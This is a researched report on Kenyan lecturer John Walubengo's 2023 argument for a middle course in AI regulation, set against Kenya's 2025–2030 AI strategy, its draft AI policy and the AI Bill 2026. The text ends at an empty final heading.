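# John Walubengo on Kenya's national AI strategy and proposed AI legislation

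## Who Walubengo is and how Kenya has tried to govern AI

John Walubengo is a Kenyan lecturer in information technology, a consultant and a newspaper columnist who writes about how the country should handle new digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023 he argued for a middle course between strict AI rules and none. Kenya's government has since launched a national AI strategy and started work on a separate AI policy. Parliament has received one draft bill through a public petition, and a senator has introduced another. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

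### Lecturer, columnist and taskforce member

Walubengo teaches in the Faculty of Computing and IT at the Multimedia University of Kenya. According to his profile in the Nairobi newspaper *Nation*, he has many years of experience in training and consulting on information and communication technology (ICT) and serves on ICT boards in Kenya and abroad.

He has also held one government appointment related to AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* entry, the minister for ICT set up the Distributed Ledgers Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce on 28 February 2018. (A distributed ledger is a database that many parties keep jointly, so that no single party controls it. Blockchain is the best-known kind.) Kenyans.co.ke's *Bitange Ndemo Selected to Lead Blockchain Taskforce* lists Walubengo among the members. It is the only source found that names him, but its ten names plus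 the chair, Bitange Ndemo, match the total of eleven members given by TokenPost, a news site.

About four weeks after the launch, Walubengo explained the taskforce to newspaper readers in *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, without mentioning that he sat on it. The mostly hopeful column gives the example of software that compares a chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones and detects a disease an expert would have missed, which could help rural areas where radiologists are scarce. But he warned that such software is only as good as its data, and that faulty data could kill. At the time, he proposed storing critical datasets on a blockchain. This protects records from later tampering but doesn't fix records that were wrong or one-sided from the start, which he was also asking about by 2023.

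The taskforce had a three-month term but handed its report to the minister, Joseph Mucheru, in July 2019, well over a year after it began. According to *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI rules, the report described the difficulty of regulation as supporting innovation and competition while protecting customers, markets, financial stability and human life. (The tracker dates the taskforce's creation to 2019, which is the year of the report.) Walubengo framed the problem similarly four years later, but the report was the joint work of eleven people and is weak evidence of what any one of them thought.

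It is unclear whether Walubengo helped write the national strategy. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, an account of the strategy by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a steering committee and a technical working group but does not name their members. No source found lists him as a member of either, and his seat on the earlier taskforce does not show that he was one.

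### KICTANet and its roundtable

Walubengo's main text on AI regulation came out of a meeting at the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a think tank and discussion forum on technology policy. KICTANet brings together people from government, business, universities and civil society. It does research, training and advocacy, and runs a mailing list where members debate ICT policy.

*Roundtable on Policy Discussion on AI in Kenya* (Kakusu, 2023) invited the members of that list to a half-day meeting on Thursday 16 November 2023 to discuss the concerns and opportunities that AI raises in Kenya and identify priority actions for policy. The list had ten seats, which were taken the same day. A consumer organisation and the founder of a group called Ai Kenya wrote in too late to ask whether they could still come.

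Walubengo's article about the roundtable, *KICTANet Initiates Dialogue on AI Policy and Regulation in Kenya* (2023), appeared on KICTANet's website on 21 November. This date is consistent with his statement at the start of the article that the roundtable took place the previous week.

KICTANet followed up in February 2024 with a policy brief. Ali Hussein, a reader on the mailing list, found it cautious about any regulation but in favour of a comprehensive national AI strategy. The government then largely followed that order, with a strategy first and legislation later. KICTANet called for comments on the draft strategy in *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025*. The organisation, which published Walubengo's article, is now one of the ministry's partners in writing the AI policy, one of the documents to which his questions apply. It is unknown whether he is involved in that work.

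### A strategy, a policy, a petition and a bill

Kenya has produced four kinds of document on AI, and press reports do not always keep them apart.

The Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 (the National AI Strategy) sets out the government's goals for AI and the projects meant to achieve them, with plans for infrastructure, data and research. It is not a binding legal instrument, as Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* points out to firms that do business in the country, so companies cannot violate it. Kihaki, in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*, an undated report in the Standard newspaper, found that the government has no dedicated budget for AI.

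A policy states the government's position on a subject, including how it plans to govern that subject and what laws it may ask for. It does not bind companies or citizens either. Kenya's National AI Strategy came first, and one of its recommendations was a policy on AI and emerging technologies. This reverses the expected order, in which a strategy carries out an existing policy. The experts working on Kenya's AI policy describe it as a foundation on which the country can build strategies, according to Chepkorir (2026), in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*.

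Citizens can also petition Parliament for a law and attach a draft. The Robotics Society of Kenya did this with the draft Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023 (the 2023 Society Bill), which would create a professional body with powers over the field. Business Daily's *Why Kenya should delay AI laws* records a meeting between the Robotics Society and the National Assembly's Public Petitions Committee in June 2024. A petition gets a committee hearing but does not put the draft on the path to becoming law, which is why White & Case's tracker lists the same draft as never introduced in Parliament. The tracker adds that the government has not backed the draft and that important private firms oppose it.

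The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (the AI Bill 2026) is before Parliament as Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) gives its main object as regulating AI in Kenya through a new commissioner's office. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), from an online bill tracker, lists the stages such a bill passes through: a first reading, a second reading, a committee of the whole house, a third reading and the president's assent. Until the president assents, the bill, like the petitioners' draft, has no legal force.

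The main steps up to the bill's first reading were these:

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2019 | The taskforce hands its report to the ICT minister | TokenPost |
| 2023 | The Robotics Society of Kenya drafts the 2023 Society Bill | White & Case |
| April 2024 | Work on the National AI Strategy begins | CIPIT |
| 8 April 2024 | The Kenya Bureau of Standards publishes a draft code of practice for AI | White & Case |
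| June 2024 | The Public Petitions Committee meets the Robotics Society | Business Daily |
| 14–19 January 2025 | The ICT ministry takes comments on the draft strategy | White & Case |
| 27 March 2025 | The ministry launches the National AI Strategy | White & Case |
| November 2025 | The ministry begins the AI and emerging technologies policy | Chepkorir |
| 19 February 2026 | The AI Bill 2026 is out in print | Parliament of Kenya |
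| 2 April 2026 | The AI Bill 2026 has its first reading in the Senate | Parliament of Kenya |

The code of practice in the fourth row is a technical standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The Bureau asked for comments by June 2024 and has not issued a final version.

### Where the policy and the bill stood in December 2026

The ministry had meant to finish the policy by June 2026. On 30 June, the government announced a committee to coordinate AI policy across its departments (Capital FM, *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy*, 2026). The draft policy became public in late July. Comments were due by 4 August, a week after Ngugi's report on the release (*Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation*, 2026). The comment period for the draft strategy had been about as short. A news search found no sign that the government had since adopted the policy.

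The bill fared worse, and in October the Senate's Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology rejected it. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector, and thought they would push local developers out of the market. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported a different reason, that AI laws should wait for a national policy.

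A sponsor can answer the first objection by cutting the fines and lightening the duties, but the second applies to any AI bill, however mild, until the ministry finishes its policy. The second objection also suggests that the policy was still unfinished in December, since there would otherwise be little reason to wait.

The committee's recommendation to shelve the bill is only advice to the Senate. The full Senate is not known to have voted on the bill, so it may not be shelved in the end.

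### The laws that already apply

Kenya therefore had no dedicated AI law on 4 December 2026, the date of the latest report. Some older laws apply to parts of the field. *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists three, and White & Case, another law firm, lists the same three.

The Data Protection Act, 2019 probably matters most. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or significantly affects them. This rule would apply to a lender whose software turned down applicants with no human involved. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018 places duties on owners and operators of critical information infrastructure, so it covers an AI system only if the system counts as such infrastructure. The Consumer Protection Act, 2012 is relevant to people who use AI products as consumers.

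Kenya has a Data Protection Commissioner who enforces the Data Protection Act, so CMS's conclusion that the country currently has no regulatory oversight of AI seems a little too strong. It is closer to the truth for uses of AI that involve no personal data, critical infrastructure or consumers.

Some Kenyans have gone to court, arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens fundamental rights, including privacy and equality. iAfrica reported that the High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to their urgent petition (a request to the court, unlike the Robotics Society's petition to Parliament). Nyamu's bill came out in print less than two weeks later.

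### What Walubengo has written about these measures

Very little of Walubengo's writing directly addresses Kenya's AI strategy or proposed AI legislation. The only text found in which he takes a position on AI regulation is his November 2023 article. It came out five months before work on the strategy began and more than two years before the AI Bill 2026. It mentions the United States, the European Union and China, but no Kenyan statute, bill or regulator.

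The article is also difficult to use as a source because some of its points may have come from other people at the roundtable, and Walubengo does not say which. He presents it as a recasting of the roundtable's discussion in terms of what it means for Kenya. The argument for a middle course seems to be his own, though he qualifies it with "perhaps". Many of the other points are phrased as questions, and he says they need more discussion.

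Apart from the 2018 column, one more piece by Walubengo on AI turned up. He wrote *ChatGPT*, an explainer for KICTANet, about three weeks into the excitement over the chatbot. For it, he asked the chatbot questions and printed its answers.

Web searches for his name together with AI regulation, the strategy and the AI Bill 2026 found no column by him on any of them. Searches of recent news under his name failed, and no search covered his interviews, the 2023 Society Bill or the policy begun in 2025. This report therefore has no direct statement from him on the strategy, the policy or either bill. He writes regularly and may well have commented somewhere, so the lack of a statement here is not evidence that he approves or disapproves. Any comparison between his 2023 questions and the later documents is an inference, and he might not agree with it.

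## Whether to regulate AI now, and how strictly

In his November 2023 article, Walubengo asks what an AI regulatory framework should look like, "if any". He discusses how strict the rules should be but does not say when Kenya should start regulating. Members of KICTANet's mailing list discussed the timing three months later, without him.

### The argument for a middle course

Walubengo begins with the United States, the European Union and China, which are competing to shape AI rules worldwide. He thinks the Americans focus on safety and security and the Europeans on human rights and data protection, while the philosophy behind China's AI industry remains unclear. He compares their aims, which a government can pursue strictly or loosely, and does not rank the three by strictness, so the comparison gives little support to a middle course. He uses it mainly to show that each wants to move first.

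He argues that in such a race, excessive rules can slow innovation, and developers in unregulated markets tend to have an advantage over those in regulated ones. He gives no figures or examples. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, makes a similar case, pointing out that the United States has no single AI law and that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field. But those companies also have far more money and computing power than Kenyan ones, so their success doesn't show how much they benefited from light regulation.

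The worry about cost is easier to defend for Kenya's own firms. Ngugi describes them as startups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. An audit takes a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large one's. These startups would lose more to foreign competitors if the rules covered only firms based in Kenya. Rules covering everyone who sells in Kenya would make foreign firms pay too, though the larger ones could more easily afford it.

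On the other side, Walubengo warns that irresponsible AI could spread if the sector is free to decide what to pursue, how and when. He also mentions existential dangers, but attributes this concern to others with the phrase "some would claim".

He concludes that the answer "perhaps" lies between strict, prescriptive regulation and a free-for-all. That leaves many options open, and other writers who favour a middle course propose different ones. Mute (2026), in *Kenya's AI regulation must catch up with innovation*, also rejects both extremes and recommends risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. Software that suggests marketing ideas would face lighter rules than software that decides who gets credit or health care. In Business Daily's *Regulate AI, but please, don't rush the machinery*, Sharon Nzuki of the accounting firm Ernst & Young proposes phasing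 regulation in. Labelling, guidance and supervised trials could come first, and penalties for high-risk systems later, once regulators are equipped to impose them. Walubengo's article offers neither a risk scale nor a timetable, and its middle course concerns who writes the rules.

### A code that industry writes and an authority endorses

Walubengo describes a process in which companies and civil society groups agree on a code of conduct, then present it to the regulatory authorities, who endorse and oversee it. He calls this self-regulation, but many scholars would call it co-regulation because a public authority takes part. He does not say which Kenyan authority would be involved, or what it could do to a firm that broke the code.

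Walubengo calls the approach fairly standard and gives the media, advertising and credit card industries as examples, without explaining how any of them works. They differ in how they make firms comply. Card companies write security rules into the contracts that let shops take cards, so a shop that refuses the rules can lose card payments. Kenya's media rules rest on a statute. An AI code would need a contract, a statute or some other means of pressure to make firms comply, and he does not propose one.

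Walubengo writes that the middle ground is "often described as" self-regulation, but warns that this approach may not address all the dimensions of AI. He therefore turns to Jovan Kurbalija's AI Pyramid, which divides AI into four layers that may each need a different response. He seems to treat a code as one possible part of the answer, so it would be wrong to count him as a firm supporter of self-regulation.

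### What makes a code binding

Kenya's media code is a good test of the mechanism because Walubengo used the media industry as an example and the code has included rules on AI since 2025. He did not make this comparison himself; the current code appeared eighteen months after his article.

Under Kenya Law's *Media Council Act* (2014), the statute behind the code, a panel of thirteen people selects the chairperson of the Media Council and seven other members. The panel's nominating bodies include the journalists' union, the media owners' association, the editors' guild, the law society, a consumer federation and the ministry. The minister nominates one more Council member directly. The Council can recommend changes to the code, and the minister can enact them. William Kabogo, then the minister, used that power in May 2025 to issue the Kenya Gazette's *The Code of Conduct for Media Practice,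 2025* (2025), which came into force on 29 July, according to Pulse Kenya's *New broadcasting code comes into effect* (2025). Industry and civil society therefore have a say in the rules and a public authority approves them, much as Walubengo describes.

But the Act, as it stood in July 2025, requires journalists and media enterprises to comply with the media code at all times, without anyone having to sign it. A Complaints Commission can order an apology, issue a public reprimand or recommend that the Council strike a journalist off its register. It can also fine a media enterprise up to 500,000 shillings and a journalist up to 100,000. Anyone who defies a direction of the Council without lawful justification commits an offence and risks six months in prison, or two years for a repeat offence. The longest prison term Ngugi reports for the AI Bill 2026, which a Senate committee rejected as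 too harsh, is also two years, but that bill's fines go much higher, to 5 million shillings or a percentage of turnover.

The media example therefore supports Walubengo's idea about who should help write the rules, but it does not show that a code can work without the force of law, because "self-regulation" of the Kenyan media is not voluntary.

The code also shows how much depends on enforcement. The Kenya Gazette text requires journalists and media firms to tell the audience whenever they have used AI to create, modify or edit editorial material. Human editors must review and approve AI-generated content before publication. Dinnah Ondari, a manager at the Media Council, told journalists that publishing AI-generated content without disclosure breaks the code, according to The Star's *Media Council of Kenya trains journalists on ethical use of AI* (2026). In GXpress' *Mishaps that prompted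 dialogue on AI use* (2026), Jacob Otieno Onyango, editor-in-chief of the Kenyan news site TUKO, considers disclosure necessary but thinks newsrooms may not need to disclose supporting tools that are not central to a story. The word "whenever" in the code leaves little room for that exception, at least where the tool edits the material.

Breaches of this rule are also hard to detect. The Complaints Commission relies largely on complaints, although the Council can raise one itself. In a Media Council survey of 3,774 people in April 2026, 63% could not identify AI-generated content, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya media trust rises as misinformation and AI identification gap grow*. Readers who don't notice undisclosed AI won't complain about it. The same problem would affect a code for AI developers, since a person whose loan application fails may never learn that software made the decision.

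In June 2026 the Council found that a live programme on the radio station Kameme FM may have partly breached the code's standards for verifying information, but it did not order a suspension, according to RadioInfo Africa's *Africa Check reports viral notice of 30-day shutdown of Kenya's Kameme FM*. The case shows that a regulator with strong powers can use them lightly, though it was not about AI and a single case can't show how the Council usually behaves.

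A newsroom's own AI policy is closer to what most people mean by self-regulation. Nation Media Group, which publishes the newspaper *Nation*, had one by March 2026. Nation's *NMG rolls out policy to guide AI use in journalism* describes a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which people keep control of work that involves AI, and adds that the company's general editorial policy takes priority. The Media Council praised the policy and said it had urged other media organisations to write their own, according to Newsline's *Media Council of Kenya welcomes AI policy framework by Nation Media Group*. Gichana cites the policy to support industry leaders' view that self-regulation has "already taken root" in Kenya.

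This is weak evidence for a voluntary code. Nation's journalists already had to follow the media code, including its rules on AI, so the company was adding detail to compulsory duties. Most AI developers have no equivalent code to follow.

### Firms that stay out, and foreign providers

Walubengo does not say what would happen to a firm that declined to join a voluntary AI code. If, as he argues, developers in unregulated markets have an advantage over regulated ones, a voluntary code would give the same advantage to firms in Kenya that stayed out, because they would save the cost of complying. The firms with the most to hide would also have the strongest reason to stay out. The government could reward firms that joined, for example by buying AI systems only from them, but he does not discuss this.

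A compulsory code covers firms that don't want to join, but it can still miss people at the edge of an industry. In November 2025, the Media Council of Kenya complained of "rogue online platforms and anonymous accounts" in its *MCK Advisory on Misinformation and Disinformation Spread by Online Platforms* and called the manipulated content a clear violation of the code. Some of these platforms may count as media enterprises under the Act, but the owner of an anonymous account may be neither a journalist nor a media enterprise. The Complaints Commission also cannot collect a fine from someone it can't identify.

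A larger gap concerns foreign companies that build AI models. The media code binds a Kenyan newsroom that uses a chatbot, but not the chatbot's maker, unless that company is also in the media business. In *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap*, Byaruhanga cites a finding that 42.1% of surveyed internet-using adults in Kenya use AI tools, and argues that this measures how much Kenyans consume foreign AI. The chatbots named in the article come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and run on computing power that foreign firms own. If only Kenyan firms joined a code, it would not cover any of these three companies.

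Kenyan customers could still make meeting the code a condition of buying from foreign suppliers. A bank might be able to negotiate this, but a person who signs up for a chatbot has to accept the company's terms. An authority that had endorsed a code could only ask foreign companies to join it, but according to Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, the bill's rules would also bind foreign companies that run AI systems in Kenya. This would give Kenya a legal claim against them, though it might still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country.

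### The February 2024 debate on whether to regulate

In *Should we regulate AI in Africa?*, posted to KICTANet's mailing list on 16 February 2024, Kaberi (2024) asked whether the push to regulate AI in Kenya and Africa was a good move or would stifle innovation. Seven people took part in the discussion. Walubengo was not one of them, and nobody was replying to his article, so the agreements and conflicts below come from comparing the texts.

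Grace Githaiga asked whether Kenya needed to regulate AI now, what the basis would be, and whether regulation would stifle innovation. Walubengo shares the worry about innovation. He partly answers the question about the basis by describing harms such as image recognition systems that wrongly identify people as criminals. He calls such risks well documented but gives no Kenyan case, so someone who wanted a reason for Kenya to act immediately could fairly remain unconvinced.

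Lawrence Muchilwa, whose view is probably the closest to Walubengo's, thought regulation was inevitable and should promote innovation safely. He had no strong opinion on whether to regulate now and called the choice a gamble, citing Chinese manufacturing as an example. He said China's intellectual property rules may have helped its factories advance quickly, but cheap counterfeits also spread to Kenya and other African countries. He wanted to lay a foundation early so that Kenya would not have to catch up once "rogue AIs" appeared. Both men see drawbacks to acting and to failing to act, but only Muchilwa considers the effects of a delay.

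Walubengo conflicts most clearly with Tevin Mwenda Gitonga, who thought the real danger for Africa was being left behind. Gitonga wanted people to build first, as Kenya had done with the mobile money service M-Pesa, and to start with a strategy if regulation had to come. Gitonga knew the M-Pesa story second-hand, and admitted to having been very young at the time. Walubengo agrees that heavy rules can hold an industry back, but his mechanism requires an industry that can already write a code. In a young sector, a few established firms would probably write most of it.

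Those firms might write rules that suited themselves. In Kaberi's thread, Gitonga blamed vested interests for the 2023 Society Bill, and Muchilwa complained that many such proposals served to keep others out and benefit a few individuals. An industry code carries the same risk. Walubengo's version offers some protection, because civil society would help write the code and a public authority would have to endorse it, but both would need to be strong enough to reject a bad draft.

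Adam Lane asked where existing law falls short. If someone uses AI to make a fake video that ruins a person's reputation or starts a riot, does Kenya need a new law, or is an existing one enough? Lane expected the answer to vary from case to case, and also asked who is "behind" an AI system and therefore liable for the harm it does. Walubengo raises the same problem with a fatal accident involving a self-driving car and finds no clear answer. But he considers what form regulation should take without first examining Kenyan law. Lane's question should come first, because the answer could show that a voluntary code is unnecessary in some areas and too weak in others. Someone seeking compensation for harm done by an AI system needs a law that settles who must pay, which a voluntary code can't do.

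Kenya started with a strategy, as Gitonga wanted. CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* describes the country's approach so far as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, but identifies a shift towards binding law. The AI Bill 2026 reopened the argument about timing. Liz Orembo, who had taken part in the 2024 thread, noted in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (2026) that the bill reached the Senate while the ministry and KICTANet were still leading consultations. The Senate committee later advised waiting for a national policy, which is also close to what Gitonga wanted.

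### Whether Walubengo's view has changed

Walubengo spoke about AI again on 7 May 2024, at a conference of African data protection authorities in Nairobi, this time about teaching. Pulse Kenya's *Kenyan lecturer who allows students to use ChatGPT explains why* (2024) reports him saying that some "old-school lecturers" were fighting ChatGPT. He described himself as "in between", saying he had no problem with it but appreciated its dangers. His students could now finish a networking assignment in a minute that used to take them a week, and he wondered whether lecturers who allowed this were still teaching.

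The remark is as balanced as his 2023 article, but a lecturer can take a moderate view of ChatGPT in class and still want strict AI laws, or none. Without a later statement from him on regulation, it is unknown whether his view has changed.

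## The four layers of AI and what the national strategy does about each

Walubengo doubted that a code of conduct could address every aspect of AI, so he used the AI Pyramid, which divides AI into four layers. The framework comes from Jovan Kurbalija, director of the Diplo Foundation, a think tank. The bottom layer is hardware, which provides computing power and storage. Above it are data, then the models that learn from the data, and finally the applications that people use. A code for developers might discourage careless use of data, but it would not lower the price of chips.

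Walubengo asks what Kenya should do about each layer and mostly leaves the answers to later discussion. Sixteen months later, the government published its plans in the ICT ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). The drafters were not replying to him, so any match between a project and one of his questions is an inference. The annex names the working group, the steering committee and the technical experts. Walubengo is not among them, though he may have attended a workshop or answered the online survey.

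The strategy sets objectives under seven themes, with "flagship projects" and indicators for each objective. Its tables do not list the cost of each project or the body responsible for it, and few projects have a deadline.

### Hardware

Walubengo expects Kenya to keep buying computing power and storage from richer countries. He calls the relatively high price Kenyan developers pay for them a barrier, but gives no figures. In The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, Michael Michie, who runs the technology firm EverseTech, also names the lack of affordable computing power as one of the biggest obstacles for startups and researchers.

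The government's main project here is to build three data centres suitable for AI within five years, as part of its aim to improve high-performance computing. One indicator is the number of centres that meet TIA 942, an American standard for data centres. Another is the share of public-sector computing capacity that joins a national AI cluster.

The *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026), a later government document, keeps the target of three centres and proposes running them on geothermal power from the Rift Valley. It concedes that Kenya lacks local capacity for advanced work such as training large models, and that unreliable, expensive electricity is a major obstacle.

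Local data centres would not necessarily make computing cheaper, because they would still have to pay for imported chips and electricity. None of the indicators tracks what developers pay. A smaller project, a toolkit for 500 AI startups, comes closer to addressing Walubengo's complaint because it would include free cloud credits and access to data centres. The credits would cut costs quickly, but only until they ran out.

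The government also wants a national factory to be producing AI chips within five years. A factory for the most advanced chips costs well over $10 billion, more than eight times the reported cost of the whole strategy. A plant for simpler chips would be more realistic, but those chips would not replace the processors that developers need to train large models. The strategy therefore plans to increase the supply of computing power in Kenya but only partly addresses its price.

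### Data

Walubengo asks how developers acquire data, whether it represents people well enough to avoid bias, whether it is copyrighted, and whether its owners should get a fairer share of the value it creates.

The strategy deals best with bias. The government plans national quality standards, data-labelling policies that address bias, and local data labs where researchers and developers can use clean, checked datasets. Indicators include the number of labs and the percentage of representative datasets. The strategy does not define "representative", though, so a set of voice recordings could qualify by matching Kenya's population by age and sex, even if it included hardly any Turkana speakers.

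The government promises to review intellectual property law but takes no position on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. It also plans a legal framework for sharing data with "appropriate incentives", without saying whether the people who supply the data would be paid.

The strategy also aims to encourage open training datasets. This could hurt data owners, because a foreign company can usually train on open data for free. The government could prevent this through a separate project to classify Kenyan data and regulate access to it, but that would make the data less open. Walubengo's question about the owners' share remains unanswered.

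Walubengo is also concerned about the people who label data by hand, for example by marking the pedestrians in thousands of street photographs. He considers this a useful source of jobs for young people, but says the work is entry-level and has many labour problems, and he asks how Kenyans can move up. Interviewees also told the strategy's drafters that many Kenyans are stuck in jobs such as data annotation. Yet elsewhere the strategy counts the young workers who label data for companies such as Sama among Kenya's strengths.

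The planned response is specialised training, apprenticeships and a career development programme. The indicators are the number of people with deep AI skills and the number of AI specialists working in Kenya. The plan answers his question about careers fairly directly, but it does little for those who stay in labelling. No project deals specifically with their pay or conditions, although the government plans to review employment law. The Cabinet has since adopted an outsourcing policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). Much labelling is outsourced, so that policy may matter more to labellers than the strategy does.

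### Models

Walubengo describes a model as a mathematical structure that learns from past data and makes predictions, such as which film a customer will like or which payment is fraudulent. He worries mainly about predictions that cause harm. He mentions the image recognition systems that wrongly identify people as criminals, and recommender systems, which choose what each user sees and could nudge voters without their knowledge. His example of the latter is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data in the 2016 American election. Investigators established that the firm had misused the data, but it is harder to show that this changed anyone's vote.

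The strategy's plans for models are mostly about building them. The government wants Kenya to become a regional hub for models that suit local needs, especially small ones that can run on ordinary devices. The plans for preventing harm, which come under governance and ethics, include local safety standards, a compulsory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector, and a way for citizens to complain. A police force would presumably have to assess a face recognition system before using it, but a shopping centre would not.

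The indicator for the ethics projects is a fall in reported incidents. This is a poor measure, because a good complaints system should increase reports, at least at first. An AI system that misidentified people would look safer if its victims did not know where to complain.

On elections, the government plans to run a public awareness campaign that covers disinformation and to partner with global technology companies to combat it. Walubengo has a broader concern, that a recommender system can influence voters just by choosing which true stories to show them. No project deals with this, and Kenya holds its next general election in August 2027.

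### The self-driving car

Walubengo also asks who takes responsibility when an AI system's recommendation harms someone. He imagines a fatal self-driving car accident and names four parties who might be liable: the carmaker, the software developer, the 5G network that delivered the stop signal late, and the passenger who failed to use the human override. He does not analyze their liability further.

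Suppose the car hits and kills a pedestrian. The carmaker chose to rely on an outside signal when it could have designed the car to slow down if none arrived. The developer's software should perhaps have recognised the pedestrian without a signal, and may have failed because it was trained on data from roads unlike Kenya's. The network operator delivered the signal late, but may never have guaranteed a delivery time and had no contract with the pedestrian. The passenger could have braked, but had been told that the car would drive itself and may have had less than a second to react.

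Any one of the four might have prevented the death. Under a common legal test, a defendant caused the harm if it would not have happened but for their conduct, and all four could meet that test. The pedestrian's family would also struggle to prove what went wrong, because the companies hold the records.

The law could make the carmaker pay the family first and let it recover money from the others later. The family would be better off, but some carmakers might decide that a small market was not worth the risk. Or a court could divide the blame, which is fairer to the companies but slower and more expensive for the family. Walubengo does not choose between such rules.

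The example also shows a weakness in the pyramid. A telecoms network has no obvious place in the four layers as Walubengo describes them, and the death results from several failures at once. Even if Kenya had a sensible policy for every layer, the family might still not know whom to sue.

The strategy does not settle the matter either. It mentions autonomous vehicles only as something AI and 5G make possible, and puts access to 5G in Kenya at 0.6%, so this accident is a distant prospect. The same problem could arise much sooner with medical or lending software. People the drafters interviewed asked for clear lines of responsibility, but no flagship project addresses liability. The government plans to review several existing laws, introduce a "soft" regulatory framework, and develop an AI act "as AI matures". This order is a compromise between respondents to the drafters' online survey who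 wanted AI to develop before it was regulated and those who wanted clear laws from the start.

### Applications

The top layer is what "Wanjiku", the Kenyan shorthand for an ordinary citizen, sees when she uses AI. Walubengo worries that she may type in sensitive personal information without understanding what else the system's owners could do with it.

The government's answer is mainly education. One objective is to improve public understanding of AI through a campaign on AI rights, misinformation and safety, measured by the percentage increase in awareness. This would help people who do not know the risk, but not those who understand it and have to accept the company's terms because they need the service. The Data Protection Act matters more for them.

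The government may soon collect such information itself. Its priority uses of AI include a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and childbirth in local dialects, and women will probably tell it things they would not tell their neighbours. The planned ethical impact assessment should apply to the chatbot, if the assessment is in place first.

Walubengo's other question about applications is who deserves credit and payment for works made with AI. The strategy proposes a national digital platform for creative work and a review of intellectual property law, but does not answer this question. Its annex, for example, credits more than a dozen of the strategy's own illustrations to ChatGPT's image generator, but does not name the people who wrote the prompts or the artists whose work the generator may have been trained on.

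### What changed after the January draft

The final text keeps the seven themes and most of the projects in the ICT ministry's draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025). These are the more important changes:

| Subject | January 2025 draft | March 2025 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | "An African leader" in AI | "A regional leader" in AI |
| Indicator for local models | Percentage of AI models that address local challenges | Number of locally developed foundational models |
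| Indicator for startup funding | Number of AI startups with at least $10 million in funding within five years | Removed |
| Enforcing safety standards | Conformity assessments and technical rules | Adds safety audits |
| Inclusion | General projects on inclusion | Adds a framework covering gender, disability and other underrepresented groups |
| Indicator for public awareness | Number of campaigns and workshops | Percentage increase in awareness |

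The new awareness indicator is better, because a ministry can hold many workshops without people learning much. The new indicator for models is probably worse. Under the draft, software that detects disease in Kenyan maize would have counted as a success. It now counts only if it is "foundational", a term that usually means a large, general model on which developers build other products. Such models need computing power that Kenya lacks, and the strategy's own project favours small models.

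Removing the $10 million threshold also took away one of the few targets that outsiders could have checked. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policies, describes the strategy's indicators as measurable, and most are, but only a few have a target, such as a 100% pass rate on cybersecurity audits and two public-private partnership projects within five years. The number of data labs has no target, so a single new lab would count as progress.

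### The cost and what the government has done

The reported cost is 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion), or roughly 30 billion shillings a year, but it is unclear what the money would cover. The headline *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* (Kimani, 2025) presents it as the strategy's budget. *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan* (Owili and Aoko) links it to a government team that William Kabogo, the ICT minister, said would help important sectors adopt AI. The strategy contains no total, and The Standard gives no breakdown and reports that the government has yet to fully resolve the financing.

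The figure therefore looks more like an estimate of what the strategy needs than money the government has set aside, especially as Kihaki found no dedicated AI budget. The strategy proposes an innovation fund, tied to a goal of spending 2% of GDP on research, and the government hopes to attract private investors. Foreign money may help, but the United Arab Emirates' $1 billion AI initiative, announced in November 2025, is for all of Africa and is smaller than the reported cost of Kenya's strategy alone.

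By late July 2026 the government had published the roadmap and a draft AI policy and set up a Cabinet committee to drive the strategy, but there were few other visible results. According to the *Implementation Roadmap*, one programme had laid 2,193 km of internet fibre in 19 underserved counties, 88% of its target, though some of this work may predate the strategy. Only 12% of households had fixed broadband.

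Searches found no report that any of the three data centres or the chip factory has opened. In April 2026, about 50 people from government, industry and investment firms were still discussing what Kenya needed in energy, computing, data, models and applications, according to The Star's *Kenya eyes leadership in Africa's AI sector* (2026). The strategy runs until 2030, so it is too early to call the large projects failures, but data centres take time to build.

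### Outside assessments

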